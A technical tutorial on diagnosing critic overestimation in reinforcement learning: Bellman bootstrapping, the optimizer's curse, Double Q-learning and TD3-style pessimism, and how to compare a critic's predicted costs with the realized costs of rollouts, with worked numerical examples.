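# Diagnosing critic overestimation by comparing predicted and realized costs

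## What a critic predicts and what counts as overestimation

In reinforcement learning and optimal control, a critic is a learned function that predicts how much cost or reward an agent will collect from its present situation onward. Agents need critics because they cannot search indefinitely far ahead. A robot that plans its next ten movements, for example, still needs an estimate of what comes after the tenth. The planner, which compares candidate action sequences and executes the best one it finds, takes that estimate from the critic. If the estimate is too optimistic, the planner steers toward situations where the predicted cost is low but the realized cost is high. Researchers usually call this error overestimation because most of the literature counts rewards, and an over-optimistic critic predicts too much reward.

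To test a critic for overestimation, we compare the cost it predicted with the cost the agent incurred. Much of the difficulty is in determining exactly what quantity the critic was predicting, and a mistake there can make a sound critic look optimistic, or the reverse.

### The agent and its future costs

At each time step $t$, the agent is in a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and incurs a cost $c_t$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule, possibly random, for choosing actions given states. To make later costs count for less, the designer picks a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 and multiplies a cost $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a cost of 10 three steps ahead counts as 7.29. Discounting also keeps endless sums finite. For example, a cost of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$.

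The true value of a state under a policy is the average discounted sum of costs that follows when the agent starts there and keeps to that policy:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[c_0 + \gamma c_1 + \gamma^2 c_2 + \dots \mid s_0 = s\right]$$

A critic $V(s)$ is a learned approximation to this quantity. A critic $Q(s,a)$ approximates the corresponding quantity when the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows the policy.

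The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* gives an example in which the cost is elapsed time, without discounting. A driver leaves the office and predicts a 30-minute trip. It rains, the highway goes well, a slow truck blocks a narrow road, and the trip takes 43 minutes, so the first prediction is 13 minutes too low. On leaving the highway, the driver predicts 15 more minutes but needs 23. The truck was probably bad luck, according to the chapter, and one slow trip does not show that the driver's predictions are too low on average.

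### LeCun's cost module

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), a position paper, applies the same idea more ambitiously in a proposed architecture for agents that can learn and plan. Its cost module consists of an intrinsic cost and a critic. The intrinsic cost is a fixed function that assigns each state an immediate level of discomfort, which for a robot might come from overloaded joints, dangerous heat or a nearly empty battery. LeCun wants this part closed to learning and outside modification so that the agent's behavior cannot collapse or drift toward something bad. The critic is trainable and predicts future values of the intrinsic cost. It lets the agent anticipate distant outcomes without running a computationally intensive simulation all the way to them, and it gives the agent a learned cost for pursuing subgoals.

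The search uses two other modules, a world model and an actor. The world model predicts which states would follow from a sequence of actions. The actor proposes sequences, looks for one with a low total cost, and carries out its first action or first few actions. The agent can also skip the search and act directly from a learned policy, which it trains to imitate the results of planning.

*Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) gives some idea of how much of this researchers have built. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), the kind of world model LeCun advocates, predicts future states in a learned representation rather than in raw pixels. The recent planners that the paper reviews minimize the distance between predicted and goal representations over a finite horizon, and their performance is promising but limited. That distance is not a forecast of accumulated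 intrinsic cost, so it seems best to treat LeCun's full cost module as a design and to look elsewhere for measurements of how critics err.

How to test such a critic depends on what it was trained to predict. In LeCun's simplest training scheme, the critic learns to predict the intrinsic cost at a single later moment. He mentions discounted sums only as one of the "more complex schemes", although the word "critic" usually implies a discounted sum. Suppose the agent incurs a cost of 1 at every step. The correct single-moment prediction is 1, while the discounted sum at $\gamma = 0.9$ is 10. A tester who compared the critic's prediction with the discounted sum would wrongly conclude that the critic was far too optimistic.

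LeCun's planner scores a plan by adding up the intrinsic cost and the critic's prediction at every predicted state, without discounting. When the critic predicts a sum of future costs, this score counts some costs several times. For example, the intrinsic cost of the third state enters once directly and again through the critic's predictions at the two states before it. The score may still rank plans usefully, but it does not forecast the total cost the agent will incur. The agent's memory also holds imagined states as well as perceived ones, so the critic can learn from costs that the agent never incurred, whereas realized cost covers only the costs recorded along a trajectory that the agent executed.

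### Bootstrapping and the Bellman target

One way to train a critic is to wait until an episode ends, add up the discounted costs and move the prediction toward that total, which is called a Monte Carlo return. Most methods instead update the prediction before the episode ends, using a later prediction. In another version of the driving example, the driver predicts 30 minutes, sits in a traffic jam for 25, and now expects 25 more. The new estimate for the whole trip is 50 minutes, so the driver can correct the first prediction before reaching home.

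Bootstrapping is this practice of training a critic on targets that contain its own prediction for the next state. The usual target is the Bellman target, the observed one-step cost plus the discounted prediction for the next state:

$$\text{target for } V(s_t) = c_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

Suppose a delivery robot crosses a lobby, a corridor and a wet ramp, at costs of 1, 2 and 10, and then reaches its dock, where it incurs no further costs. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. The critic's estimate for the ramp is far off.

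| State | Cost of the step | Critic's prediction | Bellman target | Realized cost from there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby | 1 | 6 | 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 | 1 + 1.8 + 8.1 = 10.9 |
| Corridor | 2 | 6 | 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6 | 2 + 9 = 11 |
| Ramp | 10 | 4 | 10 + 0 = 10 | 10 |

In the lobby and the corridor, the predictions are within 0.4 of their Bellman targets but about 5 below the cost the robot later incurs. Agreement with a Bellman target mostly means that neighboring predictions are consistent with each other, and consistent predictions can still be wrong. The target consists entirely of observed cost only at the ramp, the last step.

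The correction then moves backward one state at a time. If the trainer repeatedly replaces all three predictions with their targets, the lobby's prediction goes from 6 to 6.4, then to 6.04, and reaches 10.9 on the third pass. The second pass makes the lobby's prediction slightly worse because the corridor's prediction has dropped to 5.6 and does not yet reflect the ramp's correction.

*Temporal-Difference Learning* shows that the realized total minus the prediction equals the discounted sum of the one-step gaps along the trajectory, as long as the predictions stay fixed during the episode. For the lobby, the sum is 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.81 × 6 = 4.9, which matches the realized total of 10.9 minus the prediction of 6. The last term contributes 4.86 of this, so a single large gap late in the route can account for nearly all of the error at the start.

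### Planning with a short lookahead

A planner with lookahead length $H$ scores a candidate sequence by adding up the predicted costs of its first $H$ steps and letting the critic stand in for everything after them:

$$J(a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}) = \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k c_k + \gamma^H V(s_H)$$

The planner chooses the sequence with the lowest score. In most designs, the agent carries out only the first action, observes the resulting state and plans again, which control engineers call model predictive control. *Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control* (2025) uses an undiscounted version with hard constraints on states and actions. It argues that the modeled steps at the start of the plan can reduce the effect of errors in the learned value at the end.

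Suppose the robot has a second route through a courtyard, with a discounted total cost of 8 that the planner scores correctly, and cannot turn back once it enters the corridor. With a lookahead of two steps, the planner scores the corridor route at 1 + 1.8 + 0.81 × 4 = 6.04 and chooses it over the courtyard, but the realized discounted cost is 10.9. With a lookahead of three steps, the planner uses the world model's cost for the ramp instead of the critic's estimate. If the world model's cost is correct, the corridor route scores 10.9 and the robot takes the courtyard.

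*Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018) turns the effect into a guarantee. If the critic's prediction differs from the optimal value by at most $\epsilon$ in any state, the planner's performance falls short of the optimum by at most

$$\frac{2\gamma^H \epsilon}{1-\gamma^H}$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$ this comes to $18\epsilon$ for a one-step lookahead, about $2.9\epsilon$ for five steps and about $1.1\epsilon$ for ten. The guarantee is weaker than it looks from these figures, because $\epsilon$ is the largest error in any state, which no finite test set can reveal, and the formula has no term for errors in the world model. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) analyzes the same kind of lookahead but also accounts for errors in the learned dynamics and for a search that fails to find the best sequence. Looking further ahead makes the planner depend less on the critic and more on the world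 model. A wider search also gives the planner more chances to find a state whose cost the critic underestimates, which is the main reason optimistic errors do more damage than pessimistic ones.

### Rewards, costs and the sign of the error

A cost is a negative reward, as LeCun notes, so the choice between them affects only the terminology and signs. An optimistic critic overestimates reward, which means it underestimates cost. Bias is the predicted value minus the realized value, averaged over the cases tested, so its sign also depends on the units. In either convention, an optimistic error is a prediction better than the truth.

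| | Reward units | Cost units |
|---|---|---|
| The planner prefers | the highest prediction | the lowest prediction |
| Optimistic error | value too high | cost too low |
| Bias of an optimistic critic | positive | negative |
| Bias of a pessimistic critic | negative | positive |
| The drive home, predicted and realized | −30 and −43 | 30 and 43 |
| Predicted minus realized for that trip | +13 | −13 |

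On the ramp route, the robot's critic has errors of −4.9, −5 and −6 in cost units, so its bias, the mean error over the three states, is −5.3. A paper that used rewards would report the same bias as +5.3 and call it overestimation.

### A prediction is always about some policy

Now suppose there is a lift beside the ramp, and using it costs 3. From the lobby, a robot that takes the ramp incurs a cost of 10.9, while one that follows the same corridor and takes the lift incurs 1 + 1.8 + 2.43 = 5.23. The critic predicts 6 for the lobby in both cases, which is 4.9 too low for the ramp policy and 0.77 too high for the lift policy. The lobby has no true value independent of a policy, so we can't say whether the critic is optimistic until we specify one.

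In practice there are several policies to choose from. The agent may have a learned policy that proposes actions without search, and a planner that often replaces them. The data may come from an older version of either one, and the behavior policy is whichever policy chose the actions in the data. There is also the optimal policy, whose value $V^*$ is the lowest cost that any policy can achieve. A critic that predicted $V^*$ perfectly would look optimistic for nearly any agent we could test, because nearly all agents act less than perfectly and so incur higher costs than $V^*$.

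*Reinforcement Learning of the Prediction Horizon in Model Predictive Control* (2021) calls the optimal value the ideal cost to place at the end of the lookahead, but instead uses the value of the controller itself, estimated from data gathered while that controller runs. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that engineers can often design the offline training of a cost approximation and the online lookahead independently. The result may control a system very well, but the critic may predict the cost of one policy while the agent follows another. The gap between predicted and realized cost will then include both the critic's own error and the difference between the two policies.

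Replanning complicates this further because a planner's policy depends on the lookahead length as well as on the critic. In the building without the lift, lengthening the lookahead from two steps to three sends the robot through the courtyard. The true value of the lobby under the planner falls from 10.9 to 8, and the critic's error there shrinks from −4.9 to −2, even though the critic has not changed.

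## Why picking the best prediction makes it too optimistic

A critic's cost predictions can be right on average for every option and still be too low for the option the planner chooses. The planner picks the option with the lowest predicted cost, and an option is more likely to be picked when the critic happens to underestimate its cost.

If two routes both cost 10 and a critic independently predicts 9 or 11 for each with equal probability, the average prediction for each route is 10. The planner picks the route with the lower prediction, which is 9 unless both predictions are 11. Both are 11 a quarter of the time, so the predicted cost of the chosen route averages 9.5, while its actual cost is always 10. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect in decision analysis, where the predictions are estimates of each alternative's value. The paper credits Harrison and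 March (1984) with the term "postdecision surprise" for the difference between the realized value and the estimate.

### The expected minimum

Suppose option $i$ has true cost $q_i$ and the critic predicts $\hat q_i = q_i + e_i$, where the error $e_i$ averages zero. Let $b$ be the option with the lowest true cost. The lowest prediction can never be higher than the prediction for $b$, so the same holds for their averages:

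$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_i \hat q_i\right] \le \mathbb{E}[\hat q_b] = q_b = \min_i q_i$$

The two sides are equal only if no other option's prediction is ever lower than the prediction for $b$. The errors can have any distribution and can depend on one another. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) uses Jensen's inequality to derive the same result for estimated costs.

In practice, a tester sees the cost of the option the planner chose, which may be higher than the best option's cost, $q_b$. The gap between the chosen prediction and the observed cost is therefore, on average, at least as large as the gap between that prediction and $q_b$. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies how experimenters pick the best of several treatments, defines the two gaps separately. It also notes that the size of the estimate doesn't matter to someone who only wants to choose the best treatment.

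### How the error grows with the number of options

When $n$ options have equal true costs and independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the lowest prediction is too low by $\sigma m_n$ on average, where

$$m_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, n \, \varphi(x) \, \Phi(x)^{n-1} \, dx$$

Here $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. This is the average of the largest of $n$ standard normal draws, and by symmetry the smallest draw averages $-m_n$. For $\sigma = 1$:

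| Options compared | Average error of the lowest prediction | Average lowest prediction if every option costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | −0.56 | 9.44 |
| 10 | −1.54 | 8.46 |
| 100 | −2.51 | 7.49 |
| 1,000 | −3.24 | 6.76 |

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints Smith and Winkler's figures, which stop at ten options. The last two rows come from the same integral. $m_n$ keeps growing as $n$ increases, but slowly, since it never exceeds $\sqrt{2\ln n}$.

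Correlated errors reduce this bias. If the critic in the two-route example always errs in the same direction on both routes, the lower prediction is 9 half the time and 11 half the time, so the bias disappears. A neural network tends to make similar errors on similar actions, so a thousand nearly identical candidates probably behave like far fewer independent ones.

The best prediction can be too optimistic even when the errors are neither independent nor random. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) considers $m$ actions with equal true values and prediction errors that sum to zero across the actions. If the mean squared error is $C$, the highest prediction exceeds the true value by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. For ten actions and $C = 1$, this bound is $1/3$. The paper also fits polynomials to noise-free values, using a different subset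 of states for each of ten actions. The highest of the ten curves lay above the true value almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial matched every sampled point but overestimated more between them.

Equal true costs are the worst case, because then the choice depends only on the errors. Smith and Winkler also considered three options whose true values are evenly spaced, again with errors of standard deviation 1. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives an average disappointment of 0.85 when the options are equal, 0.54 when the spacing is 1, 0.21 when it is 2 and 0.07 when it is 3. The chance of choosing the best option rises from 33% to 98% over that range. Their 2006 figures for this case, which Ben-Haim's notes still reproduce, were wrong because of a mistake in the simulation.

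The original figure of 0.22 at a distance of 1 is the average gap between the winning estimate and the *best* option's true value. The decision maker loses another 0.32 by sometimes choosing a worse option. A comparison of predicted with realized outcomes would show only the total, 0.54.

### Bootstrapping repeats the selection

A planner that selects once makes this error once per decision. Q-learning, a standard method for training a critic $Q(s,a)$, builds the selection into the training itself. In cost units, its Bellman target is

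$$c + \gamma \min_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The minimum is too low on average, so the target is too low, and the trainer moves the prediction toward it. That prediction then enters the targets for earlier states, where the trainer takes a minimum again.

To see how far this goes, suppose every step costs 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and every state offers ten identical actions. The true cost is $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. At each backup, meaning each replacement of a prediction by its target, the ten predictions equal the current average $V_k$ plus fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1. The lowest of them is $\delta = 0.1 \times 1.54 = 0.154$ below $V_k$ on average, so

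$$V_{k+1} = c + \gamma (V_k - \delta)$$

Setting $V_{k+1} = V_k = V$ and solving gives

$$V = \frac{c - \gamma\delta}{1-\gamma} = \frac{c}{1-\gamma} - \frac{\gamma\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

The first term is the true cost and the second is the accumulated error, here $9 \times 0.154 \approx 1.4$. If the critic's prediction starts at exactly 10, it drops to 9.86 after one backup, 9.10 after ten and 8.78 after twenty, and settles near 8.6. The final error is almost fourteen times the noise of 0.1. At a discount factor of 0.99, the same noise would lower the prediction from 100 to about 85.

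The error compounds because the target contains a minimum. If the critic learns the cost of a fixed policy, zero-mean noise in the next prediction averages out. A critic trained on Monte Carlo returns, or on the intrinsic cost at a single later moment as in LeCun's simplest scheme, doesn't use its own predictions as targets. A planner that searches over any of these critics' predictions still makes the one-time selection error.

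In *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, Thrun and Schwartz (1993) calculated the effect for Q-learning with rewards. They assumed errors uniformly distributed between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. With $n$ equally good actions, each backup then overestimates the target by $\gamma\epsilon(n-1)/(n+1)$ on average. They expected the problem to be worse in navigation, where many movements are about equally good, than in game playing, where usually only a few moves are good.

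They also showed how overestimation can ruin a policy. Suppose the only reward is 1, received at a goal. The true value shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ with each step away from the goal, and the agent uses this decrease to tell which way to go. Repeated overestimation can cancel the decrease. With five actions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, they expect Q-learning to fail in the worst case once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.94. For a path of 60 steps, their analysis requires $\epsilon$ below about 0.0094, less than 1% of the reward. These bounds assume deliberately unfavorable conditions, but learning did fail completely in their simulated robot task at $\gamma = 0.98$.

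### Actors trained by gradient

With continuous actions, such as joint torques, a trainer can't list every action and pick the one with the lowest predicted cost. Many methods instead train an actor network to propose actions, adjusting it in small steps in the direction that lowers the critic's predicted cost. The selection effect can still arise, even though these methods don't take an explicit minimum.

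Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, argue that it does. They compare two small updates of equal size to the same actor. One follows the learned critic $Q$ and gives the policy $\pi_c$. The other is hypothetical, follows the true cost $Q^\pi$ and gives $\pi_t$. In cost units, and averaging over states, their argument is

$$Q(\pi_c) \le Q(\pi_t) \le Q^\pi(\pi_t) \le Q^\pi(\pi_c)$$

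The first inequality holds because, for small enough steps, following the critic's own gradient lowers its predicted cost at least as much as the other update does. The last holds for the same reason, with the true cost in place of the predicted one. The middle one is the assumption that the critic doesn't overestimate the cost of $\pi_t$ on average. Together they imply that the critic underestimates the cost of the actor just trained with its gradient.

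The argument depends on this assumption and fails if the critic is sufficiently pessimistic. The error from one update may also be tiny. Fujimoto and colleagues worry about feedback, in which the critic rates a bad action too highly, the actor moves toward it, and the critic's next targets then include that action. They found clear overestimation in trained agents.

### Choosing with one critic and scoring with another

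The selection error arises because the same noise affects both the choice of action and its score. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) proposed separating the two by training two critics, A and B, on different experience. To compute a target for A, the trainer picks the best next action according to A but uses B's prediction for that action. If B's errors are independent of A's and average zero, B's prediction for the chosen action is right on average.

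A double estimator gives an unbiased estimate of the true cost of the action A picks. If anything, this estimate is too high relative to the lowest true cost, because A sometimes picks the wrong action.

Van Hasselt's roulette experiment shows how large this overestimation can be. The agent chooses among 170 one-dollar bets, which lose about 5 cents each on average, and an action that ends the game and pays nothing. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, ordinary Q-learning valued every bet at more than $22 under one learning-rate schedule and at more than $9 under another. Double Q-learning approached the true values much faster. In a small grid world, Double Q-learning's value estimates were about as far from the truth as Q-learning's after 10,000 steps, but its policies were clearly better, so the size of the error alone is a poor guide to how much it harms the policy.

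In deep reinforcement learning, the second critic is often less independent than the theory requires. Van Hasselt and colleagues used a delayed copy of the first network as the second critic, which reduced overestimation in Atari games. Fujimoto and colleagues found that a delayed copy hardly helped with gradient-trained actors, because the actor changes so slowly that the two networks remain nearly the same. They instead trained a pair of critics and used the more pessimistic of the two predictions, which is the lower one for rewards and the higher one for costs.

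This makes the target more pessimistic when there is less selection error to correct. Suppose both critics have independent Gaussian errors of standard deviation 1, critic A chooses among $n$ actions with equal true costs, and the target uses the higher of the two predicted costs for the chosen action. The average error is then $m_{n+1} - m_n$, where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. The target is 0.56 too high on average with one action, 0.28 with two and 0.05 with ten, so the correction nearly cancels the selection error when there are many actions but overshoots when there are few. Using more critics makes the target more pessimistic still. The highest of ten independent predictions for a single action is 1.54 too high on average.

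Duan, Guan and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic*, object that using the more pessimistic of two critics' predictions can introduce considerable bias. Fujimoto and colleagues accept some pessimism because an actor tends to avoid actions whose predictions are too pessimistic, so those errors spread less. Their two critics also learn from the same stored data and the same targets, so both can be too optimistic about the same action, in which case taking the higher of their two predicted costs doesn't help.

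### Predictions that already allow for noise

Smith and Winkler instead recommend treating each estimate as noisy evidence and combining it with prior knowledge. This gives each option a posterior mean, which is its average true cost given all the predictions. The planner chooses using only those predictions, so knowing which option it chose adds no information. The chosen option's posterior mean is therefore still the right expectation of its true cost, and the expected disappointment is zero.

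Suppose true route costs vary around 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and the critic's errors also have a standard deviation of 1. Half of the variation among predictions is then noise, so the posterior mean of a route's true cost lies halfway between its prediction and 10. Among ten routes, the lowest prediction averages 7.82. Moving it halfway to 10 gives 8.91, which is also the average true cost of the chosen route.

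Shrinking all the predictions toward the mean by the same factor keeps them in the same order, so the planner chooses the same route but predicts a higher cost for it. When some predictions are noisier than others, the order can change. A prediction of 8 whose error has a standard deviation of 1 rises to 9, while a prediction of 7.5 with a standard deviation of 2 rises to 9.5.

This works only if the assumed distributions are right, and Ben-Haim's objection is that it isn't clear where they should come from. If someone in the ten-route example believed that true costs had a standard deviation of 2, the adjusted prediction would average 8.26, which is still 0.65 too low. Training a critic to minimize squared error does encourage some shrinkage, but I wouldn't

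 count on it for actions that are rare in the training data.

### Three causes of the same gap

Suppose a robot's critic predicts an average cost of 8.5 for the routes the robot takes, but their actual average cost is 10. Choosing routes with the lowest predicted cost could produce this gap when the predictions are noisy, even if the critic has seen plenty of data about every route. In that case, its predictions for routes picked at random would be right on average, and more data would reduce both the noise and the gap.

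The critic may also be extrapolating to actions missing from its training data. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) points out that such predictions can be arbitrarily wrong, in either direction. Picking the best prediction then favors those that are too optimistic. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes how the critic predicts too low a cost for unfamiliar controls and the policy increasingly selects them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that bootstrapping carries the error back to other states.

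One experiment by Fujimoto, Meger and Precup comes close to isolating this cause. They trained two agents at the same time on Hopper, a simulated hopping robot, using the same algorithm and the same data, which only one of the agents collected. Both agents selected among noisy predictions, but the one that never tried its own actions performed much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the other's stayed stable. An agent that learns from a fixed dataset can't correct an optimistic error by acting on it and observing the result. More data from the same behavior policy may not help if that policy never takes the overestimated actions.

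Acting in the environment doesn't fully prevent extrapolation error. *For SALE* (2023) observed it in online training with a method that gives the critic a much larger learned representation of each action, expanding 8 numbers to 256 in one simulated task. The paper hypothesizes that this makes unseen actions look more different from familiar ones.

Finally, the critic may predict 1.5 too little for every route, even those the robot doesn't take. As van Hasselt and colleagues note, a uniform error preserves the ranking of actions, so there is no reason to expect a worse policy. The error becomes a problem when the predicted cost must stay under a fixed limit. The error in the ten-action example above is also uniform, because every state there is identical. In real tasks, however, the critic underestimates cost more in states with many similar actions than in states with few. For example,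 with noise of 0.1, if a state has ten actions that each truly cost 10, the lowest prediction averages 9.85. That state then looks better than one whose only action truly costs 9.9.

A critic with the same error in every state can still make a planner choose the wrong plan if some plans finish early. Suppose the planner looks two steps ahead with a discount factor of 0.9, and the critic's cost estimates are all 1.5 too low. A plan that reaches the dock within two steps doesn't use the critic, so its score is correct, say 5. A plan still under way after two steps scores 0.81 × 1.5 ≈ 1.2 too low. If its true cost is 6, it scores about 4.8, and the planner chooses it over the plan that costs 5.

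## Comparing predictions with the costs of executed trajectories

In the examples so far, we knew the true cost of every route. With a real agent, a tester has to estimate it, usually by running the agent from many starting points and adding up the costs of each run. Comparing these totals with the critic's predictions is the most direct way to measure the critic's bias. The comparison is easy to get wrong, because running a slightly different policy or stopping the runs too early can produce a gap as large as a bad critic would.

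### The procedure

To measure the bias of a critic $Q(s,a)$ under a policy $\pi$:

1. Freeze the critic and the policy, so that neither changes during the test.
2. Draw $N$ starting pairs $(s_i, a_i)$, each a state and an action.
3. Record the critic's prediction $Q(s_i, a_i)$ for each pair.
4. Put the agent in state $s_i$, execute $a_i$, and then follow $\pi$ until the task ends or $T$ steps have passed.
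5. Add up the discounted costs of this rollout, $G_i = \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \gamma^k c_{i,k}$.
6. Subtract to get the difference $d_i = Q(s_i, a_i) - G_i$.
7. Report the mean difference $\bar d$, the standard deviation of the differences, and the normalized bias $\bar d / |\bar G|$, where $\bar G$ is the mean realized cost.

For a critic $V(s)$, the policy also chooses the first action. Each realized cost depends partly on chance, so a single difference between predicted and realized cost is weak evidence of bias. Over many rollouts, the chance variation averages out and the mean difference approaches the bias.

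Here is the calculation for four rollouts of the delivery robot:

| Start | Predicted cost | Realized cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 14 | −4 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | +2 |
| 3 | 8 | 16 | −8 |
| 4 | 14 | 16 | −2 |

The mean difference is −3 and the standard deviation is 4.2. The mean realized cost is 14, so the normalized bias is −0.21, and the critic underestimates the cost by about 21% on average. Four rollouts are far too few to conclude anything.

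### Where the rollouts start

The starting states determine which predictions the average covers. If every rollout starts where the task begins, the test shows how well the critic forecasts a whole task, but it yields only one difference per episode. A tester can instead treat every state along an executed trajectory as a start, because the costs that followed it are already recorded. This gives many more differences and weights each state by how often the agent visits it. It also works on a physical robot, which a tester can't place in any state at will.

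Many agents also keep a replay buffer, a store of past experience from which the trainer draws examples. It includes states that earlier policies reached and the current one avoids. Suppose the robot's critic is accurate wherever the current policy goes but underestimates cost by 20 near a staircase that only earlier policies approached. If staircase states make up 30% of the buffer, the bias is 0 over the states the current policy visits and −6 over the buffer. Both figures are correct, but the buffer figure matters more for training because the trainer computes its Bellman targets from the buffer. The figure for visited states matters more for predicting the costs the current policy will incur.

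A stored state comes with a stored action, which the current policy might not choose. The tester can record the critic's prediction for either the stored action or the policy's action, but the rollout has to begin with the same action.

### Which policy to run and which costs to count

The comparison is fair only if the rollouts use the same policy and costs as the critic's training targets. In Q-learning, the target uses the lowest predicted cost in the next state, so the rollouts should always take the action with the lowest predicted cost. During training, an agent usually also takes some random actions to explore. If it does so on 5% of steps and each random action adds 2 to the cost, exploration adds an average of 0.1 per step, or about 10 to the discounted sum at $\gamma = 0.99$. Leaving exploration on during the rollouts would then make a perfect critic appear to underestimate the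 cost by about 10.

Q-learning trains the critic to predict the cost of the optimal policy, which the agent may not have learned yet, but comparing predicted and realized costs can still reveal errors. If the predictions were exact for the optimal policy, the action with the lowest predicted cost would be optimal in every state, and the rollouts would incur the predicted cost on average. A gap therefore means that some predictions are wrong, though not necessarily those at the start of the rollouts.

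Soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used method for continuous actions, needs different rollouts. Its policy is random by design, and the trainer rewards this randomness with an entropy bonus. In reward units, the target is

$$r + \gamma\left(Q(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi(a' \mid s')\right)$$

where $a'$ is an action sampled from the policy and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The critic therefore learns to predict future bonuses along with future rewards. If the bonus averages 0.05 per step, the bonuses after the first action add up to $0.99 \times 0.05 / 0.01 = 4.95$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. A rollout that counts only rewards would make a perfect critic look 4.95 too optimistic. The bonus can also be negative with continuous actions, because $\log \pi$ is positive wherever the probability density exceeds 1, and then the same omission makes the critic look pessimistic. To correct for this, the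 tester samples actions from the random policy and adds the discounted bonus at each step after the first.

Predicted and realized costs also have to use the same scale and discounting. In the Atari experiments of van Hasselt and colleagues, the agents learned from rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, so their predictions are comparable with sums of clipped rewards but not with game scores. Researchers often report performance as an undiscounted total. If each of 1,000 steps has a cost of 1, that total is 1,000, but the correct prediction at $\gamma = 0.99$ is almost exactly 100.

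### Measurements in Atari games and simulated robots

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested DQN, which combines Q-learning with a deep neural network, on 49 Atari games. Regularly during training, they ran an evaluation phase of 125,000 steps and averaged the network's highest prediction in each state. After training, they ran the best policy for several episodes and averaged the discounted reward that followed each visited state. An unbiased critic's average prediction would have matched this realized average by the end of training. They observed overestimation in all 49 games, by varying amounts. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the predictions grew so large that the researchers plotted them on a logarithmic scale, and the scores dropped as the overestimation began. But in Pong, DQN played optimally despite a slight overestimate.

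Double DQN, a variant of DQN that scores actions with a delayed copy of the network, produced predictions much closer to the realized values. The median score also rose, from 93.5% of the human level with DQN to 114.7% with Double DQN. In Centipede, however, the score fell from about 8,300 to 4,100. The settings had been tuned for DQN, which may account for some of the loss.

This design can misstate the critic's bias during training because the realized average comes from the finished agent. Suppose that halfway through training the critic predicts a return of 6, the current policy earns 4 and the final policy will earn 9. Comparing the prediction with the final policy's return makes the critic seem to underestimate the return by 3, when it overestimates the current policy's return by 2.

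Fujimoto and colleagues ran the current policy each time they measured overestimation. They tested DDPG, which trains an actor using the critic's gradient, on two simulated walking robots, Hopper and Walker2d, over a million training steps. They compared the critic's average prediction over 10,000 states with the average discounted return of 1,000 episodes started from states in the replay buffer. DDPG's critic clearly overestimated the return. Training two actors, each with its own critic, partly reduced the overestimation, and using the lower of two critics' predictions reduced it greatly.

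Kuznetsov and Filchenkov (2021), in *Solving Continuous Control with Episodic Memory*, followed a similar procedure every 5,000 steps during the first 100,000 steps of training. They found that TD3, Fujimoto and colleagues' complete method with its pessimistic pair of critics, still overestimated on Hopper and Walker2d. The two results are compatible because one covers only early training and the other is a large reduction in bias, not its elimination.

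Kuznetsov and Filchenkov also compared the current policy's returns with returns stored from earlier episodes. The stored returns were lower because worse policies had produced them. Using them instead of new rollouts to measure the critic's bias therefore exaggerates its overestimation. If the critic predicts a return of 60, the current policy gets 55 and the stored episodes got 40, the estimated bias is +20 instead of the true +5.

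All these measurements compare one average with another, so they don't measure how much the error varies from state to state. In *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) instead subtracted the realized return from the prediction for each state and action the agent visited. They ran the current policy from random initial states and reported the mean and standard deviation of the differences. They argued that the standard deviation matters as much as the mean, since a uniform error may not be harmful.

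They also introduced the normalized bias, which divides the bias by the average return, because returns can change a great deal during training. An error of 5 is 10% of an average return of 50 but only 1% of an average return of 500. Normalization makes these cases easier to compare, but the result depends on an arbitrary zero point for rewards. If the designer of an endless task adds 1 to the reward at every step, all returns rise by 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. A critic that learns the new rewards equally well still has an error of 5, but its normalized bias falls from 5/50 = 10% to 5/150 = 3.3%. When rewards and penalties nearly cancel, the denominator approaches zero and the normalized bias can become very large. I would therefore report the unnormalized bias beside it.

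Chen and colleagues used these measures to investigate why agents often fail when they update the critic 20 times per environment step. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, SAC with 20 updates per step had an average bias that fluctuated during training and a large spread across states. Averaging an ensemble of critics reduced the spread. Their own method, REDQ, trains ten critics and computes each target using the more pessimistic of two chosen at random. For most of training, it underestimated by a small, nearly constant amount with very little spread, and it learned much faster than the other two methods.

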